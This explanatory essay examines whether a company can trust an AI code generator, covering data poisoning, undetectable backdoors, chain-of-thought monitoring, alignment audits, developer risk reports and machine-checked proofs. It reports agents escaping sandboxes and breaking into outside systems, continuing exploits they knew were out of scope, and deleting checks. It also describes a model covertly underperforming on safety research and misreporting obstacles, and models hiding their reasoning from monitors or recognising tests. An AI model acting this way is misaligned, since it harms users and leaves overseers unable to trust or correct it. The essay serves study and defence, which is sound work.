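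Booz Allen's results give CrowdStrike's finding only modest support. According to the technical appendix, the researchers scored 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, an average of fewer than eight for each model in each of 27 settings. With so few runs, a 5% change for DeepSeek means very little, though the 130% change for Qwen3-Coder is worth testing with more runs. One setting was a financial institution in Tibet, but the appendix gives no vulnerability figures for it. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out that Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government work while selling AI evaluation services. Booz Allen does call the results a snapshot from a single experiment and says that it has no proof of intent. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that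 nobody has produced solid evidence for officials' fears of hidden backdoors in Chinese models.

The political explanation is plausible but unproven. For a company choosing a generator, the cause matters less than the possibility that a few words in the standing instruction can change the rate of insecure code by several percentage points. The company can test for this by running the same tasks with and without its name, country and line of business in the instruction. It cannot run this test for a phrase that an attacker has chosen and kept secret.

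### How a trigger gets into a model

Developers train generators on web pages and public code that almost anyone can write. An attacker can therefore try to influence a model by placing chosen examples where the developer will collect them, without needing access to the developer's computers. Researchers call this *data poisoning*.

Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a huge amount of text, which made the attack look impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents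 into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, but this made almost no difference to the attack. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely weakened the attack. The poisoned fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

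Gibberish is easy to notice, though, and Anthropic's own summary stresses that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes. Training a model to write subtly insecure code in one particular situation might take many more examples, and Souly and colleagues leave that question open. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that follow pre-training, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors planted after pre-training can survive safety training.

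The obvious defence is to inspect the data before training the generator, either by looking for suspicious documents or by training a small model on a doubtful dataset to see what it learns. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found one way the second check can fail.

Researchers told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect, so the difference came from adding the harmless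 lists.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the 5,000 lists, the task and the name always occur together, so training can link the hidden trait to either, and the task is the more prominent of the two. The ordinary lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple regression model captures the idea:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

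Here $L$ is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 76%. This is close to what happened, although the values were picked for illustration and the formula leaves out some of the other results.

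Developers sometimes openly ask for bad behaviour in the instructions of training examples, so that the model will not learn to behave that way unasked. In another experiment, closer to programming, Clarke and colleagues did this with examples of test gaming. After training on only these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so an ordinary test would have missed the change.

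A company that buys fine-tuning data therefore learns less than it might hope from testing that data separately. It has to test the model trained on the full mixture, and those tests can still miss a trigger. Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. The experiments used two small language models and an even smaller image classifier, with poison that the researchers had built. In several earlier studies, clean data weakened a poison or left it unchanged.

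### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain a backdoor that no examination of the finished model, however clever, would expose.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, here loan applications to approve or reject. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest firm can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

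The first of the two main results is that the firm can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions disagree. This holds for testers who can run both versions as often as they like but cannot look inside them. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can create. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would amount to forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible, as does much of internet security.

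In the second result, the testers can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. For every efficient test $D$ that examines a classifier and answers "backdoored" or "clean",

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[D(h) = \text{backdoored}]\bigr| \le \text{negl}(n).$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, a measure of the problem's size. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$, so the test does essentially no better than guessing. The dishonest firm uses the prescribed algorithm and the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training.

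Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result for two simple kinds of model. The first, random Fourier features, is an older technique that passes the data through randomly chosen waves. The second is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof of undetectability for the first assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices have no efficient solution. The proof for the second assumes the same about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data.

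Neither kind resembles a language model that writes code, and nobody has proved the second result for the way developers train such models. The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can make an undetectable backdoor in these cases, but it does not suggest that such backdoors are common. It rules out a universal detector, an efficient procedure that can take any model from an untrusted source and certify it clean.

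A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the algorithm correctly with random numbers it did not choose. They also analyse adding noise to each input, which can destroy the small alteration that the key produces. Adding noise works only if the defender knows roughly how large the alteration is, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. Further training is less promising, because they show that the signature-based backdoors can persist through it.

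*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, which teach the model when to misbehave. If training can teach the model the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule, so an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. This helps after an incident, when investigators have some triggering prompts and want to know what else would set off the backdoor. It helps less beforehand, because the result is about reconstructing a trigger from known examples, and Kaneko states that detecting whether a backdoor exists is a different problem.

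Unlike the bank's classifier, which answers only yes or no, a code generator produces output that can be checked for harm. A backdoor in the generator can do harm through its code only if the code itself is harmful. The theorem doesn't limit checking that code, so a sound checker would still work.

### When the trigger is the test itself

A generator could also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Benchmark tasks tend to be short and self-contained, with invented companies and no history of earlier work. Any regular difference between tests and real jobs can act as a trigger, even if no attacker planted it.

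Models show signs of recognising tests. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the group warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so its behaviour might differ in normal use. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better because of it, and these evaluations covered an agent's general conduct rather than secure programming. Still, the warning applies to any score a company intends to rely on.

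If a generator recognises 99% of tests as tests and always writes safe code when it does, only about 30 of 3,000 clean results carry any information about how it behaves in production. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate in production is then about 10%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 were informative. Testers cannot make this correction because they do not know which tests the generator recognised.

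Private tasks based on the company's own work should be harder to recognise. Testers can also keep checking code after deployment and compare its flaw rate with the test results. A much higher rate in production would be a warning, though it could also mean the real tasks are harder. A matching rate would be reassuring about common flaws, but a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered would not change either rate. Auditors looking for such a backdoor have to examine the model itself for signs of hidden aims.

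## What can be learned from the model's internals, reasoning and training?

A generator's weights determine how it will respond to every request, including one with a trigger that nobody has tried. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a saboteur can hide a backdoor in some models so that no efficient search will find it, but most flaws are not hidden with cryptography. Investigators can look for these flaws by measuring activity inside the network, reading what the model writes while it reasons, or searching for hidden aims with whatever tools they have. For small networks, they can also prove that certain failures are impossible.

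### Finding a concept inside a network

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes the result on. A *neuron* is a unit that computes one of these numbers, which is high on some inputs and low on others. *Interpretability* researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

Their simplest tool is the *linear probe*. To build one for the insecure habit of pasting a customer's text into a database query, researchers would run the model over thousands of programs, half of them with such a query, and record the activations $a$ at one layer. They would then choose numbers $w$ and $b$ so that

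$$P(\text{pasted query}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the programs with the flaw and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also works on programs that the researchers held back, the activations carry information about pasted queries. The model may still make no use of that information. To find out, researchers can shift the activations along the direction $w$ and see whether the model writes different code.

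Probes need little enough computation to run constantly. At OpenAI they form the first layer of monitoring, ahead of models that review an agent's reasoning and actions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so a live case from September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed to detection.

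A probe finds only what researchers choose to look for, so discovering an unexpected mechanism requires reading the network without choosing in advance. For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were unsuitable for this because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. In a well-known image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express the activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. But this method can produce meaningful-looking features even from a network with random weights, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

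In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the neurons. He said the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, including those of flames and foxes' faces. He also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his preliminary estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper still to follow.

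Progress since 2023 is real but hard to measure. That year, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so luck cannot explain the increase, but a looser standard might explain part of it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too generously. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%.

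Even with a correct label for every neuron, a company could not predict what code the network will write. Nanda worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something quite different in combination with another. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and real mechanisms may involve far larger groups. Leaving 2% to 4% of the poles unexplained also matters, because in a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Language models look less opaque than they did in 2023, but nobody can yet read one well enough to rule out a backdoor.

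### Reading the model's reasoning

Most leading models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a model's plans. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so when a problem takes many steps that build on one another, it has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the text is a convenient place. An agent that has to work out how to fool a set of tests may therefore write down how it will do so.

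The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes OpenAI agents that noted, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", and then decided to continue because the task was impossible and their peers were doing it. The agents' commands alone would not have shown whether they knew they were breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

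Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model needs the text to think and can't alter it to suit a reader. Both conditions are weakening. In March 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. Later that year it tested whether models could alter their reasoning on request. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

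The causes suggest the trend will continue. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues tracked how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text after pre-training are also better at reasoning silently. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Some changes to a network's design also help it reason silently. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one that OpenAI has already made, which lets a model compute for longer before each token of its reasoning.

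The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, and its results agree. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what they reveal. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties useful for monitoring are weakening faster than they had expected. Monitoring actions is no easy substitute, because when testers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

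OpenAI researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on the others. Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that in most of the original sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour. A company that relied on reading the reasoning would therefore have received worse code without a warning. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly.

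This also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitors may have missed more.

Developers might be able to restore some of the signal. Punishing a model whenever a monitor dislikes its reasoning is risky, because the model can learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward reasoning $C$ for its mutual information with the output $Y$:

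$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty, so the reward is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The training needs no monitor, and it helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. But reasoning can make code very easy to predict without revealing why the model chose it. For now, an explicit plan to cheat is strong evidence against the code, but innocent reasoning is weak evidence for it.

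### Audits for a hidden aim

An *alignment audit* is a search for a model's hidden aims. Testing whether audits work requires running one on a model whose hidden aim is already known, as Anthropic researchers did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers built a model that tried to get high scores from *reward models*, the systems that rate answers during training. They first trained it on invented research papers describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and to Python code that names variables in an unusual style. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

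Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all succeeded. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the data and provoked the model into behaviour that revealed the problem. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

That is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the exercise was easier than a real audit because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data described the quirks in plain English. A real saboteur would leave fewer clues, and auditors who found nothing could not tell whether the model was clean. One team's failure is also thin evidence about audits without access, though that team clearly failed because it could not trace an odd answer back to the documents that caused it.

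Anthropic has since tried to automate the work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent identified the same hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. OpenAI also uses agents to draw bad behaviour out of its models. These agents have caught models using someone else's credentials, deleting checks that blocked a task and inventing replacement data without telling the user, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*. These audits do not show how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, because the agents set out to provoke it.

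### Proving something about the network

Probes and audits can miss problems, but a mathematical proof covers every input in a specified set. To verify a network $f$, researchers choose a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, then try to prove that $f(x)$ is in $Y$ for every $x$ in $X$.

A very small network shows how this works. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let

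$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose the property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A quick method tracks the range of each quantity. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both be positive. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. The other case is symmetric, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs.

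Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 such neurons, for which a naive search would face about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. It avoids most of them by splitting a neuron into cases only when necessary. The networks came from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, and each had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. *Reluplex* proved that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs that violated some other properties.

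Code generators are vastly larger, and their safety is also harder to define mathematically. For the smaller network, "straight ahead" is a range of angles and the advice is a comparison of five numbers, so both can be written as inequalities. No such inequality identifies which English prompts request an invoice service or which programs would fulfil those requests securely. A code generator's direct output is a set of probabilities for the next token, but a program's safety depends on how thousands of tokens work together when the program runs. Researchers could in principle prove that a model will not choose a certain token after a certain prompt, but that would be of little use to the company.

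If somebody did write a precise definition of a secure invoice service, the company could check each program the generator produced against it. Proving that one program meets the definition is much easier than proving that a network with billions of weights will never write a program that fails it.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Because no proof is available, developers combine weaker kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July of that year. It rates the risk that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, for example by misusing their access inside the company, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that this is up from "very low" in the previous report.

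Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and *pervasive*, meaning present in most situations. It supports this with four narrower claims: experience with earlier models and its alignment test results each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

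Several moderate arguments can combine into a strong one, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with even odds of misalignment and that each of four arguments alone would reduce the chance to 20%, or odds of 4 to 1 against. If the four are independent, the odds multiply to 256 to 1, and the chance falls to 0.4%. If they all depend on the same assumption, it may stay near 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine more than one of the arguments.

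Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, such as when a trigger is present. It argues that the expected harm is low and that monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it does not call this kind of misalignment very unlikely.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples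 that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than that version suggested.

For a company buying a code generator, this "low" is less reassuring than it sounds. An argument from limited capability weakens as models improve. The assessment also concerns catastrophes, and a few stolen invoices would not count as one. A model that could not evade a whole company's security for months might still be able to hide one extra condition in an invoice function. The assessment also does not estimate how often the models write insecure code by accident.

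### What a developer, an evaluator and a customer can each learn

Developers can see the most because they have the weights, the training data, the full reasoning and records of what their models have done. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). No outsider could have done this search, but an earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed a relevant set, and Anthropic found the fourth break-in only after it noticed the gap while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Using this much access also takes a great deal of labour. Anthropic's first misalignment safety case, on Claude Opus 4, took six months and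 involved hundreds of people, as Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to play down bad news, but sees only what the developer agrees to show. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Better access can improve an evaluator's judgment while others still have to take that judgment on trust. METR had much more access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued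 that publishing the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The teams are also small for the job. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, said of METR's similar arrangement that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," as quoted in Global Security Mag's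 *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

A customer with ordinary paid access is in much the same position as the audit team that failed. The customer can send requests and study the replies, but has neither the weights nor the training data and may not see the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI vendors let outsiders monitor, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and withheld the original. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models returned no reasoning by default. A summary written by another model can omit an important part of the reasoning.

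Customers who download an open-weight model can run probes on it and read its reasoning in full, though they rarely get the training data. But every customer receives the finished code and can check it without permission.

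## Can a machine-checked proof replace trust in the generator?

A machine-checked proof can replace trust in the generator for the property it covers, provided the proof checker works and the generator cannot tamper with it. The proof holds for every input, whoever wrote the code. The company still has to trust the checker, the compiler and some other programs, but it can study these once and then use them for everything the generator writes.

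### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is easy

Suppose an invoice function receives a position $i$ and looks it up in a list of $n$ invoices, numbered from 0. The generator has included a check that $i < n$. To find out whether the function can ever read outside the list, a *program verifier* writes a formula that is true exactly when something goes wrong:

$$i < n \quad\text{and}\quad (i < 0 \ \text{ or }\ i \ge n).$$

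It passes the formula to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here $i = -1$ does (for any list), so the function has a bug. If the generator adds a second check, $i \ge 0$, the formula becomes

$$i \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad i < n \quad\text{and}\quad (i < 0 \ \text{ or }\ i \ge n).$$

No values satisfy this. The solver answers "unsatisfiable", which means that no input can make the function read outside the list.

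Anyone can confirm the bug by putting −1 into the first formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" gives no such value to test, and solvers are large programs that have bugs. If a solver gives that answer wrongly, unsafe code looks proved safe. Researchers therefore make solvers produce a certificate that a much smaller program can check.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example. The variables $x$ and $y$ can each be true or false, ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The solver has to show that no choice of $x$ and $y$ makes all four of these clauses true:

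1. $x \lor y$
2. $x \lor \lnot y$
3. $\lnot x \lor y$
4. $\lnot x \lor \lnot y$

With two variables, one can simply try all four combinations. Each extra variable doubles the number, so this soon becomes impossible. The certificate avoids the search with two steps, each carrying a hint that lists which clauses to use and in what order:

5. $x$ (hint: 1, 2). Suppose $x$ is false. Then clause 1 requires $y$ to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So $x$ must be true.
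6. Contradiction (hint: 5, 3, 4). Clause 5 makes $x$ true. Clause 3 then requires $y$ to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

The solver had to discover which clauses to combine. The checker only follows the hints, so it can be simple enough for people to prove it correct, and it rejects a forged certificate at the first invalid step. Certificates can be very long, but a simple program can still work through them. The largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes, and nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short one.

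Loops make the search harder. A loop may run any number of times, so a proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. For a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1, a suitable invariant is that the total after $k$ passes is $k(k+1)/2$. Checking it takes one line of algebra:

$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2} + (k+1) = \frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{2}.$$

But the formula appears nowhere in the code, and somebody has to think of it.

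Proofs took a great deal of work when people wrote them by hand. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of code. Kleppmann argues that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

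### Proof-carrying code, translation validation and CompCert

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to code from strangers. An operating system might run a user's small program for filtering network traffic inside its core, where a bad memory access could crash the machine. With *proof-carrying code*, the receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only the current packet of data. The sender supplies the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.

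The receiver works out from the program what the proof has to establish, and checks the proof against that. Otherwise a sender could attach a valid proof about some other program. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program also obeys the policy, so the receiver doesn't need to know anything about the sender.

A proof about source code covers the running program only if the compiler translates the code faithfully, which Thompson's compiler did not. In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed *translation validation*, in which a separate program checks each translation, however complicated the compiler is. If a compiler has replaced $x \times 2$ with $x + x$, for example, the validator looks for a value of $x$ on which the two differ and tries to prove that there is none.

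Machine-checked proofs also work when an AI system rewrites existing code. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that produced 92 faster rewrites across 17 repositories, each with a proof that it is equivalent to the code it replaced. The old code, including any bugs, served as the specification, so nobody had to write a new one.

Xavier Leroy and his colleagues took a more ambitious approach and proved a whole C compiler, CompCert, correct once and for all. Roughly, they proved that if the source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the compiled program does only what the source allows. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how another team tested CompCert in 2011 with large numbers of random programs. The team found no bugs in the optimisation stages that the proof covered, but found some in the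 front end, which the proof did not cover.

Work of this kind is becoming much faster. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel took six weeks to port CompCert to Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The port was easier than the original work because the agents had a finished design and its proofs to follow.

### A system that trusts neither its agents nor its solvers

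Many popular verifiers rely on a solver without checking its answers. Verus, for example, accepts a Rust program if a solver called z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. Its verdict therefore depends on the correctness of both z3 and Verus's own translation of the program into formulas. A generator rewarded for passing the verifier could learn to exploit a bug in either.

Philipp's system assumes that any AI agent or solver may be wrong or cheating. The agents, most of which run on Claude Opus 5.5, build programs that check solvers' certificates.

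1. A person decides what to build, and agents write a specification in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a proof.
2. The person reviews whether the specification means what was intended, while other agents search for counterexamples. The system then freezes the specification and blocks the agents that implement it from making changes.
3. Agents write a first checker and prove in Isabelle that it accepts a certificate only if the formula really is unsatisfiable.
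4. Other agents write a second, faster checker in Rust and use Verus to prove the same thing about it.
5. A separate agent rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats all the tests. An agent's evidence about its own work does not count.
6. Every result comes with a "trust manifest", a list of what it still depends on without proof.

No person reads the generated code or proofs. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while a person has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications.

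The second checker creates a circular dependency because its proof depends on Verus, which relies on z3, one of the solvers the checkers are meant to check. To address this, Philipp extended z3 to write certificates and ran the checkers on every answer z3 gave Verus. The first checker breaks the circle because its proof depends on Isabelle, not on Verus or z3. The system also validated the last stage of Verus's translation into formulas.

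Both checkers certified 3,710 of the 3,726 solver queries, and a separate chain of tools certified the other 16, which involved arithmetic on individual bits. Certification and validation together took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus took to verify the same code.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on unfamiliar software. Of the queries, 3,533 came from the three Rust checkers that the agents had built for different kinds of solver, and the other 193 came from 17 example programs, none written by outside developers. Philipp acknowledges that the certificate format covers the code it was built for. If the system cannot handle a query, it reports "not certified", so poor coverage would make it less useful but not less safe.

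The manifest still includes Isabelle's core, several compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust code, and some parsers that no person has read. Philipp knows of three bugs in Verus that let it accept a false statement. Checking z3's answers does not catch these bugs, because Verus sends z3 the wrong query and z3 solves that query correctly.

### Wrong answers from solvers and checkers

The distrust was justified, since Philipp found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. For example, z3 reported that no subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} contains 0 and has four members when combined with itself, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is an obvious solution.

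The checker drat-trim read −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks base 8 in some programming languages. When one clause required $x_8$ to be true and another required $x_{10}$ to be false, it treated the two clauses as contradictory and accepted a false proof. Another checker accepted a final contradiction with no hints to support it.

The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, so it produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. A checker that relies on the solver's version of the problem would accept such a proof, which is why the receiver in Necula's scheme works out independently what must be proved.

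None of these errors affected the 3,726 certified queries. Philipp reported five bugs to the maintainers of z3 and clasp, another of the five solvers, and they fixed four within three days.

### Attacks on the system itself

Philipp also planted 61 defects to see which would get a passing verdict.

| Type of attack | Attempts | Successes before fixes |
|---|---|---|
| False certificates | 5 | 0 |
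| Attacks on the translation into formulas | 39 | 0 |
| Edits to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden commands that switch off part of the proof check | 4 | 2 |
| Tests that test nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Changes to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

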